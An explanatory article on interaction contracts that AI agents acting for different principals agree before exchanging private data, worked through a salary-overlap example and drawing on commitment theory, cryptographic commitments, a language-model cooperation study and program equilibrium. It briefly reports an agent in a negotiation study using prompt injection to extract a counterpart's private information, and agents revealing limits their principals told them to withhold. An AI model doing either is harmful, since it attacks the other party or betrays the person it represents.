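# Interaction contracts that AI agents agree before exchanging private data

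## Agents with different principals and the terms they set first

An interaction contract is a set of terms that AI agents working for different people or organisations accept before they exchange any private data. The terms specify what form the result will take, what either side may use it for, and what the agents may disclose during the exchange. Such a contract is useful when two parties need an answer that depends on secrets from both of them, but neither wants to reveal its secret to the other. For example, a job candidate and an employer would both like to know early whether they could agree on pay, but whoever reveals their true limit weakens their bargaining position.

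An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model (LLM) in a loop: the model plans a step, carries it out using its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), and found that companies still mostly use agents in-house or in narrow roles such as answering customers' queries. When agents do negotiate with outsiders, the outsider is often a person. Pactum's agents, for example, bargain on Walmart's behalf with suppliers, who are represented by people for now.

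In *Project Deal*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put AI agents on both sides of transactions. Employees gave Claude their asking prices and preferred negotiating style in an interview, and the agents did everything else until the people met to swap the goods. The agents closed 186 deals in a week, worth just over $4,000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. In October 2026, a job candidate sent his own agent to an interview with an AI recruiter, and the two botched his salary negotiation, as Dorn reports in *Job Candidate Sends His Own AI Agent to an Interview* (2026). This is a single anecdote, told for humor, and doesn't show how often such negotiations go wrong.

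### Principals and counterparties

A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for and answers to. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents with different principals. The paper defines an interaction as multi-principal when two or more independent principals each have at least one agent in it and no principal has authority over the others' agents. In its hypothetical example, Alice and Bob are engineers on the same team. Alice's agent is fixing a security bug in the same login files that Bob's agent is reorganising, and neither engineer can tell the other's agent to wait.

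When all the agents answer to one principal, that principal can settle any conflict between them. Alice and Bob have no one who can do this, and Qian and colleagues add two more difficulties. An agent cannot assume that its counterpart is honest or working properly, and the records of what happened are split between the two sides. The split records are probably the most serious problem for private data, since a candidate cannot search an employer's servers for a number the employer promised to delete. Distrust is also reasonable. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes a study by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School that ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One agent tried to extract private information from its counterpart by prompt injection, which means planting text that the other model will treat as an instruction.

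In the salary example, the candidate and the employer are both principals, and each has an agent. In contract theory, a branch of economics, "principal" conventionally means the party who offers the contract, as in *Privacy in Sequential Contracting*, so the employer would be the principal and the candidate the agent. The law of agency is closer to the meaning here because it deals with people who act on someone else's authority, though its rules developed around human agents. Desai (2026) argues that ordinary software engineering, such as the split between client and server programs, handles several of the worries about AI agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent.

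Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, covers almost exactly this case. It defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. An AI agent negotiating for a different person is a "non-principal agent". Claude need not follow that agent's instructions, and should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing its interests. However, Anthropic counts itself among Claude's principals, so if the candidate and the employer both use Claude, their agents share a principal. The company describes itself as a background presence that does not normally step into conversations. It takes no side on the candidate's pay, and neither the candidate nor the employer can command both agents, so it seems fair to treat the case as multi-principal.

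Each principal gives its own agent a mandate. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that bargain for people with counterparties such as recruiters, the mandate includes a reservation value below which the agent must never accept an offer. In 47% of the test situations, it also forbids the agent to mention one sensitive fact. Colliander, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that Anthropic has explored having users sign a document, rather like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and its rules. Such a document governs only the user's own agent, so the two sides need to agree terms with each other to set limits on the counterparty.

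### Why the terms come first

Suppose the candidate will accept 92,000 a year or more and the employer will pay up to 100,000. The candidate's agent sends the figure 92,000 and then asks the employer's agent to promise confidentiality. The employer has little reason to agree, because it already has the figure. If it agrees anyway, the candidate cannot check whether it keeps the promise. The figure may remain in a log, a backup, the text the model will read at the next exchange, or a recruiter's memory. Even if the employer deletes the figure, it is too late if the recruiter has already decided to offer 92,000 instead of the 97,000 they would otherwise have offered.

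The employer faces the same risk, since a candidate who learns of the 100,000 limit will ask for 100,000. The two figures differ by 8,000 a year, and each side can gain part of that only at the other's expense.

Reid and colleagues call the underlying condition "cross-boundary irreversibility". Once data has passed to another organisation, the sender cannot undo the transfer alone. The sender needs the recipient's cooperation, a dispute procedure or the courts, all of which are slow compared with agents that exchange messages in seconds. (Inventors have long had a similar problem, because a buyer who has seen an idea may no longer need to pay for it.) Problems also tend to start after the handover, as researchers at J.P. Morgan stress in *AgentCrypt* (2025). An agent with legitimate access to a figure can message it to a human, share it with another agent, pass it to a tool, store it, or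 compute something new from it. Deciding whether to grant access does not cover any of those later steps.

Telling the agent to keep the candidate's number private may not be enough. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a used-car seller who asks $15,000, would accept $12,000 and tells the agent not to reveal the minimum. When a buyer asks for the lowest price the seller would accept, the agent answers $12,000. Reid and colleagues report that real agents routinely reveal information they were told to withhold. Even if both agents kept their figures private, the original question of whether the figures overlap would remain unanswered.

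Companies already agree terms before moving data in data spaces, which are shared systems for exchanging data while keeping control of it. *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* (2026) describes a sequence in which a consumer requests a catalogue, the provider returns descriptions of what it has, and both must agree a formal usage policy before the data itself is transferred. The salary check needs a stricter arrangement, because neither side should receive the other's raw figure. *Facilitating Agreements without Information Disclosure* (Bires, 2025) proposes one in which two LLMs with full knowledge of both parties' confidential information talk to each other and pass back only a limited part of it.

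### The salary check

Both sides know that the candidate's minimum lies between 64,000 and 127,000, in steps of 1,000. That makes 64 possible values, or six bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. The candidate is willing to let the employer learn only as many of those bits as it takes to settle whether an interview is worthwhile. Before either agent sends its figure, both accept a contract with three parts.

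An output schema is a machine-checkable description of every result an interaction may return. Here it allows only "overlap" or "no overlap", so an answer of "overlap, but only just" would fail the check, as would any answer containing a number. With 92,000 on one side and 100,000 on the other, the correct result is "overlap".

The contract limits the purpose of the exchange to deciding whether to interview. This limit is necessary because even the permitted answer reveals information. An employer that reads "overlap" learns that the candidate would accept 100,000 or less. The employer may use that knowledge to schedule a meeting, but not to set the offer, and may not pass it on to another recruiter.

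The disclosure policy, the rules on what an agent may reveal, to whom and when, allows one session and bans sharing raw figures and retaining inputs. The one-session limit prevents the employer from working out the exact minimum by rerunning the check with invented limits. It would start at 95,000, where either answer would cut the 64 possible minimums to 32. Each further run would halve the remaining values, leaving only one after six runs. The ban on raw figures covers anything else the agents write to each other during the session. The ban on retention requires the inputs to be deleted once the check has returned its answer.

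Someone or something still has to compare the two numbers. If the employer's agent did it, that agent would need to see the 92,000. The parties could instead use a relay, an intermediary that receives both inputs and returns only the agreed output, or do the same job with special hardware or cryptography. These options differ a good deal in whom the parties have to trust, but the terms can stay the same.

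### Neighbouring kinds of agreement

A legal contract creates obligations between persons or companies, and a court can enforce them after a breach. An interaction contract governs a single exchange between programs and may or may not have legal force. The two can work together. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a standing agreement between enterprises that covers what their agents may do with each other, who bears the losses, what triggers revocation and how the companies resolve disputes. One company could prove to another, without showing the contents, that it is bound by such an agreement. An employer and a large recruitment agency might sign one and then run thousands of salary checks under it, but a lone candidate probably would not.

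A smart contract is a program that carries out terms automatically, today usually on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Nick Szabo coined the term in 1994, and two years later Ian Grigg introduced the Ricardian contract, which ties legal prose to machine-readable data. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed* reports a recent Ricardian deal between two incorporated AI agents. Smart contracts are good at moving money when a condition holds, but a public blockchain is a poor place for a secret minimum salary because anyone can read what is on it. Much of the research on contracts between AI agents also concerns actions and payments. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents had eight turns to agree terms before a game began, and in some versions the terms were a promise to transfer up to 20 points at the end. These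 contracts did not limit what a player could learn. Automatic execution also does not make the terms sensible. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match.

A software interface specification describes the fields and format of the messages two programs may exchange. The output schema in an interaction contract is a small specification of this kind, and the part engineers will find most familiar. But a specification normally leaves out what the recipient may do with a valid message, and a shared format does not guarantee that both sides will interpret the data the same way. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent reading the same order record, which lists the item as coffee, the quantity as 18 and the date as 03-07-2026. The buyer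 expects 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier plans 18 crates on 3 July. The salary check has the same weakness unless both sides have agreed on what the figures mean, such as annual base pay before tax in one currency.

A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, comes closest in aim to an interaction contract. Under an NDA, one party receives the secret and promises not to spread or misuse it. An employer that had signed one would know the figure of 92,000, and if it then offered 93,000, the candidate could hardly prove that the figure had influenced the offer. An interaction contract is meant to keep the other party from receiving the secret, which leaves less to police afterwards. *NDAI* (2025) applies this approach to inventions. AI agents assess the invention inside a sealed computing environment, and if they reach no deal, the environment deletes both the invention and the record of the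 talks. The scheme rests on two large assumptions, that the environment is fully secure and that the agents can judge the invention well enough. An interaction contract also still relies partly on promises, because the one-word answer reaches the employer and the purpose term covers it much as an NDA would.

### Basic terms from game theory and cryptography

In game theory, a game is any situation where each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as their own. A payoff is a number showing how good an outcome is for a player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy.

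If two parties have swapped figures and promised to delete them, but a secret copy is worth something to whoever keeps it and nobody can detect one, each side does better by keeping a copy whatever the other does. The only Nash equilibrium is then for both to keep copies, even if both would prefer that neither did. The salary check adds private information, a fact that affects the payoffs and that only one player knows. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, point out that earlier theory on how mutually transparent programs can commit to cooperate had neglected private information.

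A hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find two different files with the same hash, so two agents can compare hashes to confirm that they have accepted identical terms. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes the same technique for detecting later tampering with agents' outputs. However, a bare hash is a bad way to hide a candidate's minimum salary, because the employer could hash all 64 possible minimums and see which one matches. The candidate's agent can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the figure before hashing it.

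A digital signature is a string that someone computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact message.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates to keep its contents from the machine's operator. Remote attestation is evidence, signed by that hardware, of which software the enclave is running. (Reid and colleagues use "attestation" more broadly, for any claim about an agent that a counterparty can check without taking the issuer's word for it.) In the salary check, both agents could ask for this evidence first, and send the two figures only to an enclave whose program compares them and returns one of the two permitted answers.

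## Commitment: what makes a promise binding

A negotiator can gain by giving up options. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Simply refusing to go higher achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then paying $17,000 would cost him a total of $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this, and has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

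The bet is a commitment device, meaning anything that makes a promised action binding, or penalizes breaking the promise, in a way the other party can see. Schelling describes how such devices can fail. If the seller doesn't know about the bet, it only restricts the buyer. If the seller has already bound himself to take no less than $19,000, there is no sale. The seller might also offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. The third party would probably accept, since it earns nothing if the house sells for $16,000.

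Sending an agent with fixed instructions can have the same effect as the bet. Schelling was writing about people, such as a buyer whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 and will not meet again for months. A principal's mandate to an AI agent could work the same way, but only if the counterparty can check the mandate and has reason to think the principal won't change it during the negotiation.

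### Commitments, threats and promises

Schelling (1980) distinguishes several moves that ordinary speech treats as the same. An unconditional commitment fixes an action in advance. For example, a candidate's agent might be unable to accept anything under 97,000, whatever the employer does. A conditional commitment fixes how the agent will respond to what the other side does.

A threat is a conditional commitment to do something you would rather not do if the condition were met. The candidate could threaten to sue over any misuse of their salary figure, even though the lawsuit would cost more than it could recover. If the lawsuit would recover at least what it cost, Schelling calls the statement a warning, because the candidate is only describing what they would do anyway.

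Schelling first defines a promise as a commitment that the other party welcomes, but his better definition is a commitment that the other party can either enforce or release. "We will delete your figure" is an unconditional promise, while "We will send you our limit once you are bound to delete it" is a conditional one. Threats often need promises to work. For example, a government that wants spies to come forward has to offer them immunity as well as threaten to hunt them down. Schelling ultimately treats threats and promises as two aspects of one tactic, in which a player binds itself selectively and conditionally. An interaction contract consists mostly of conditional promises, since neither side wants to be bound unless the other is.

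### Why a bare promise of privacy fails

Suppose there is no relay, and the candidate must decide whether to send their minimum, 92,000, directly to the employer. The employer has promised to use it only to decide whether to interview. If the employer keeps the promise, it later offers 97,000, which is 5,000 above the candidate's minimum and 3,000 below its own limit. If it breaks the promise, it offers 92,000, so the candidate gains nothing and the employer gains 8,000. If the candidate withholds the figure, the two interview without knowing each other's figures, and some of the talks fail. Say the candidate then gains 2,000 on average and the employer 1,000.

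| Gains in thousands a year (candidate, employer) | Employer keeps the promise | Employer breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate sends the figure | 5, 3 | 0, 8 |
| Candidate withholds the figure | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

Once the employer has the figure, it gets 8 by breaking the promise and 3 by keeping it. The candidate can work this out beforehand, so they withhold the figure and take the 2. Both sides end up with less than they would have had from a kept promise. The employer may have been sincere when it made the promise, but the candidate can't see that and has to judge by the incentives.

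A large enough penalty for breaking the promise can change the result. With a penalty of 4,000, the employer still nets 4,000 by cheating, compared with 3,000 by being honest, so the candidate still withholds the figure. Any penalty above 5,000 makes honesty the better choice, so the candidate can safely send it. With a smaller penalty, the employer would only be imposing a loss on itself. Schelling finds the same kind of threshold in his own examples.

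The penalty also has to be enforceable. Schelling says enforcing a promise requires an authority that can punish and some way of telling whether punishment is due. If the candidate would catch misuse only one time in ten, the stated penalty has to be above 50,000 to have the same effect. If the candidate could never catch it, which is nearly the case for promises to delete data, no penalty is big enough.

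Who collects the penalty also matters. Suppose the employer would owe 6,000 to an outside company that holds the bond. Before breaking the promise, the employer could pay that company 1,000 for a release and still be 4,000 better off than if it had been honest. The company would also gain, since it gets nothing from an honest employer. The house buyer's bet has the same weakness. If the penalty goes to the candidate instead, only the candidate can waive it, and they would want at least the 5,000 they stand to lose.

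An irreversible mechanism instead removes the right-hand column of the table. If the figure goes only to an enclave that compares it and then deletes it, the employer cannot misuse it. The candidate then compares 5 with 2 and sends the figure. Nobody has to detect or punish misuse afterwards, but the candidate needs to be confident that the mechanism works as its makers describe.

Only the employer is tempted to cheat in this game, so binding the employer is enough. When both sides hand over secrets, both are tempted, and if only one binds itself, the other can still cheat it. Each would therefore accept being bound only if the other is bound too.

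### The commitment folk theorem

Commitments of the form "I will if you will" can fail to determine what the parties will do. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, use the example of two people planning a holiday. If each will go exactly when the other goes, their commitments allow both to go or both to stay at home. If one will go exactly when the other goes, but the other will go exactly when the first stays at home, no outcome is consistent with both commitments.

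*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) avoids this problem by making each player's commitment depend on the other player's commitment, rather than on the resulting action. This kind of commitment, called a device, assigns an action to every device the opponent might choose, so any pair of devices gives exactly one outcome. Programs that read one another's code work in much the same way.

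Their simplest example is a divorce settlement in which each spouse can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. Lawyers know each other's type. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. For example, each spouse gets 2 if both sides cooperate and 1 if both are aggressive, but if only one side is aggressive, that spouse gets 3 and the other gets 0. Without lawyers, both spouses would be aggressive. If your spouse has hired a flexible lawyer, however, you get 2 by hiring a flexible lawyer too, 1 by hiring a tough lawyer or being aggressive without one, and 0 by cooperating without one. Both spouses hiring flexible lawyers and cooperating is therefore an equilibrium.

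The general theorem covers any two-player game with a finite number of actions. For each such game, Kalai and colleagues construct one set of devices whose equilibria include every achievable outcome that is "individually rational" for both players, meaning that each gets at least as much as they could still get if the other were trying to keep their payoff as low as possible. Outcomes can involve chance, such as tossing a coin to decide who gets their way. The devices are voluntary, so either player can ignore them and play the original game, and the opponent's device cannot then react to the action that player picks.

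In the construction, each player submits a plan for what both of them will do, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two plans are identical, a fixed rule adds the numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to draw an outcome with the probabilities in the plan. If the plans differ, both players take their fallback actions, which each has chosen to keep the other's payoff low. A player who submits a different plan therefore gets no more than a hostile opponent would have allowed. Neither player can rig the draw alone, because if either number is uniformly random, the fractional part is too, whatever the other number is.

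The theorem assumes that the devices read each other without error, that each one completely determines its owner's action, and that both players know all the payoffs. The last assumption is false in the salary check, where the two limits are secret. For private information, Kalai and colleagues give only an example. Two players who cannot talk must meet where a treasure is buried, and each knows whether it is in her own town. Without devices, their chance of finding it is at most two in three, but with devices they always succeed because each player's choice of device conveys what she knows. In the salary check, a candidate would not want her choice of terms to reveal her salary floor in the same way.

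Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem allows too many outcomes. In the table above, the candidate can always get 2 by withholding the figure, which limits the employer to 1. The kept promise, with gains of 5 for the candidate and 3 for the employer, is therefore a possible equilibrium. So is a contract that lets the employer misuse the figure 60% of the time, which gives the candidate an average of 2 and the employer 6. The candidate does no worse under this contract than by withholding, so it has no reason to back out. Withholding, with gains of 2 and 1, is also an equilibrium.

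Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a huge stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the parties would probably choose the same contract if they could talk first, even if nothing they said was binding. Another approach is to restrict which commitments are on offer. Xiong (2018) proves in *Commitment Design* that a suitable protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Efficiency rules out the outcome in which the candidate withholds, but the two sides would still have to bargain over which contract to adopt, because gains of 5 and 3 and gains of 2 and 6 are both efficient.

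### When the other side cannot see the commitment clearly

*Commitment and Observability in Games* (Bagwell, 1995) shows that the advantage of committing first disappears if the second player's observation of the first player's choice is even slightly noisy.

In the salary game, suppose the employer first decides whether to install a system that deletes the candidate's figure after use, and the candidate then checks whether the system is there. If the check is perfect, the candidate sends the figure only if the system is installed. The employer therefore installs it and gains 3 instead of 1.

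Suppose the check gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. If the candidate is certain that the employer always installs the system, any report that the system is missing must be a false alarm, so the candidate sends the figure anyway. But then the employer can leave the system out and gain 8. The candidate anticipates this and withholds the figure. The same is true if the check is wrong one time in a million.

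One reply is that this reasoning applies only to players who make the same choice every time. If they can randomise, there is another equilibrium much closer to the one with perfect observation. With a 1% error rate, the employer installs the system about 98.5% of the time. The candidate always sends the figure after a good report and sends it about 28% of the time after a bad one. The candidate now has reason to take a bad report seriously, because the system really is missing in 60% of those cases. The employer gains about 2,990 on average, almost the full 3,000, and the shortfall shrinks towards zero as the error rate does.

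Commitment can therefore still be valuable when the check on it is noisy. But there is also still an equilibrium in which the candidate always withholds, so the employer benefits from committing only if the candidate expects it to have done so. In practice, the check might be remote attestation of the employer's software, and its errors would include undiscovered security flaws.

Economists had already disagreed about a more extreme case, in which a player delegates a decision to an agent and the opponent cannot observe the delegation. Kalai and colleagues cite Katz and Shapiro, who argued in 1985 that unobserved delegation could not really change the equilibrium of a game. In 1993, Fershtman and Kalai argued that such delegation could drastically change the payoffs under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

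### Cryptographic commitment

Cryptographers use "commitment" in a narrower sense. A commitment scheme lets a sender fix a message now and reveal it later. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) defines one for a single bit, 0 or 1. The sender computes two strings, a commitment and a key, from the bit and some random data, and sends only the commitment. Later the sender reveals the key, which the receiver uses to confirm the bit.

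The commitment scheme must be hiding and binding. It is hiding if no receiver with realistic computing power can tell a commitment to 0 from a commitment to 1, and binding if the sender cannot open a commitment to one bit as the other. Halpern and colleagues define a version with perfect binding, in which each commitment corresponds to only one bit. A receiver with unlimited computing power could therefore work out the bit.

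Neither property makes the sender do anything. Halpern and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a game in which player 1 seals one of two options in an envelope and player 2 then picks an option. Player 1 can then open the envelope or destroy it, and wins only by opening it to show a different option from player 2's. Destroying the envelope counts as a loss, because otherwise player 1 could avoid losing by destroying it.

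In the salary check, the candidate's agent could commit to 92,000 before hearing anything from the employer. If it later learned that the employer's limit was 100,000, it could no longer claim that its figure had been 99,000 all along. However, the scheme would not establish that 92,000 was the candidate's true minimum, force the agent to open the commitment, or stop the employer from using the number once it was opened. Those things depend on incentives, or on a mechanism that removes the choice.

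The two kinds of commitment can be useful together. Kalai and colleagues describe two people who both want one indivisible item. Each submits a 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope, along with a contract that gives the item to one of them if the numbers match and to the other if they don't. Either person can guarantee even odds by choosing at random. Kalai and colleagues point out that cryptography can replace the envelopes. Each person publishes a large number, the product of either two or three primes, and in practice nobody else can tell which until its owner reveals the factors. But whoever reveals last already knows who has won and may stay silent if they have lost, so the contract would need to treat silence as a loss, as in the envelope game.

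### Contracts between language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models use arrangements like these. They used six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted as two. The models played each other in four social dilemmas, games where everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. These were the prisoner's dilemma; a public goods game, in which three players decided whether to pay into a shared pot; the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers could undercut each other; and a trust game, in which an investor handed over money that a partner could keep. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

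Without a mechanism to help them cooperate, the newer models almost always defected, including those that did not reason before answering. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Under reputation, players changed partners each round and saw their new partner's recent history. One version also showed them the histories of that partner's past partners. Under mediation, players could let a third party act for them, following a public rule based on how many players had delegated. Under contracts, players attached payments to actions.

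Each model proposed a contract that set how many points a player would receive from the others, or give to them, for taking each action in the game. The models then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the one with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. The winning contract took effect only if every player signed it.

A good contract can be very simple. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A contract could transfer 2 points to each cooperator from the other player. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each player gets 2. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector gets 1. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. This depends on software detecting every action and transferring the points automatically.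 A contract that fined an agent for keeping a copy of a salary figure would have no software to detect the copy or collect the fine automatically.

Except in the trust game, at least one proposed contract won approval from every player 70% to 90% of the time, and all players then signed the winning contract even more often. In the results below, 0% means everyone scored what they would if all defected, and 100% means everyone scored what they would if all cooperated. The "after selection" column comes from a 1,000-step simulation in which users moved towards higher-scoring models.

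| Mechanism | All four games, models mixed evenly | All four games, after selection | Trust game, average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | 4.6 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 23% | not measured | 6.6 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 32% | not measured | 8.0 |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% | 9.3 |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% | 8.8 |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% | 8.7 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation in these games, so the large differences come from how well the models used them. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, and in one such equilibrium everyone refuses to sign. Tewolde and colleagues left out non-binding talk because defecting remains the best choice whatever the players say beforehand.

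Contracts' lead came mostly from the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts scored about 1.84 points and mediation 1.83. The trust game is the closest of the four to a candidate sending a figure to an employer, and there contracts scored slightly below both repetition and mediation. The models were also worse at writing contracts for that game. Claude's proposals made cooperation an equilibrium 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

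The trust game averages also don't show who gained. If the investor trusts and the partner shares, each gets 10 points. If the partner keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing, so the average is still 10. A high average therefore shows that investors handed over the money, but they may not have got any of it back.

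## Program equilibrium: agents that read each other's code

A computer program can serve as one of the commitment devices that Kalai and colleagues describe, if the other side can read its code before it runs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes what happens when every player commits this way. It starts from a point John von Neumann made about computers in the 1940s, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

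In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the other players' programs and outputs an action, or a probability for each action. The players then get the original game's payoffs for those actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

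### Sharing with an identical program

Suppose the candidate's agent and the employer's agent each hold data the other would find useful. Each chooses once, at the same time as the other, whether to share or withhold its data.

| Points (candidate, employer) | Employer shares | Employer withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Candidate withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If the employer shares, the candidate gets 5 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If the employer withholds, the candidate gets 1 by withholding and 0 by sharing. The employer faces the same choice, so both withhold and get 1 each.

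Now suppose each side submits a program, and both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, share; otherwise, withhold." The programs are identical, so both share and each side gets 3. If the employer submits anything else, the candidate's program withholds, and the employer gets 0 by sharing or 1 by withholding, both worse than 3. The candidate would also do worse by switching, so the two identical programs are an equilibrium.

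In the program game, an employer that switches to withholding makes the candidate's program withhold too, whereas in the ordinary game the switch doesn't affect what the candidate does. Sharing is still not guaranteed. If both sides submit programs that always withhold, neither can gain by changing its own, so that is also an equilibrium.

The matching program needs access to its own text. The rules can supply it, or the programmer can write a quine, a program that reproduces its own text. Every program also has to finish. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a programming language without loops, while *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows a default, such as treating a program that never finishes as having withheld.

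Tennenholtz extends the construction to any number of players and any finite game. Everyone submits the same text, which lists an action for each role and a punishment for each possible deviator. If player 2's program differs from the agreed text, all the others choose the actions that keep player 2's payoff lowest. An equilibrium of this kind can give the players any payoffs they could reach by acting independently, as long as each gets at least the payoff the others could hold them to. The devices of Kalai and colleagues can also coordinate on a joint lottery. A single text with a part for each role suits the salary check, where the candidate and the employer do different things.

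The matching program is fragile because it compares text and ignores behaviour. If the employer's programmer renames a variable or adds a comment, both programs withhold and each side gets 1, although both programmers wanted to share. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to identify them all in advance.

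### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues have the program search for a proof instead of comparing texts. Their program, FairBot, shares if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will share with it, and otherwise withholds. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never shares with a program that withholds from it.

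It's less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each shares only if it can prove that the other will, so both sharing and both withholding seem consistent with the code.

Löb's theorem settles the matter. It states that if a system of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P. A consistent system can therefore prove this implication about itself only for statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because the implication seems like it should hold for every P.

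Let P be "both FairBots share". If P had a proof, there would also be separate proofs that the first FairBot shares and that the second does. Each FairBot would find the proof about the other and share, so P would be true. This argument relies only on the code of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can carry it out and prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P, so both searches succeed and both FairBots share.

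The result depends on requiring a proof for sharing rather than for withholding. A program could instead share unless it can prove that the other program will withhold. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that two such programs both withhold, by the mirror image of the argument above, although their rule looks more generous than FairBot's. The paper also settles an open question about what happens when one of these programs meets a FairBot with a limited proof search. The program shares and FairBot withholds, so in the table above they would get 0 and 5.

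FairBot is much less brittle than the matching program. Two FairBots can share even if their programmers used different languages, and often even if the bots search for proofs from different axioms.

FairBot also shares with a program that shares with everyone, so it gets 3 when it could get 5 by withholding. Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect and propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would withhold from a program that always withholds. PrudentBot shares with FairBot and with copies of itself, but withholds from unconditional sharers. The second proof needs an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot withholds from a program that always withholds only because its search for a proof fails, and showing that no such proof exists requires consistency. It's debatable whether PrudentBot is an improvement for private data, because a candidate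 may not want an agent that exploits careless counterparties.

Proof-based programs need enough computing time and the other side's complete code, which must be simple enough to reason about. Barasz and colleagues describe a finite FairBot that checks every proof up to a fixed length and works if that limit is high enough, but they acknowledge that such programs are often very inefficient. Duclaux and colleagues used mathematics to work out what their programs would do, because running the proof searches would be impractical.

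Rice's theorem also implies that no procedure, however much computing power it has, can tell for every possible program whether it will share. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites the theorem as an obstacle. Many individual programs are easy to analyse, but the counterparty chooses which program to submit and can choose one that is not. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing that code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly.

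### Programs that simulate each other

A program can also run the other program to see what it does. The obvious version, "run the other program against me and copy its action", never finishes when it meets itself, because each simulation starts another.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixes this by having the program share without checking the other program, with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies the result. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the whole program in five lines of Python.

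Suppose ε is 5% and two of these programs meet. Each has a 5% chance of sharing without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program, which follows the same rule. The resulting chain contains 20 programs on average and runs past 100 only about 0.6% of the time. When one program finally shares, the program simulating it copies that action, and so on back to the start, so both sides always share.

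If an employer submits a program that always withholds, the candidate's program shares 5% of the time and withholds otherwise. The employer then averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 points, well below the 3 it would get by sharing.

The employer might also share only some of the time. If its program shares with probability p, the candidate's program shares with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p, and the employer's average payoff is 1 − p + 4q − pq. With ε at 5%, this payoff rises steadily from 1.2 when p is 0 to 3 when p is 1, so the employer does best by always sharing. For these payoffs, always sharing is best for any ε up to one third.

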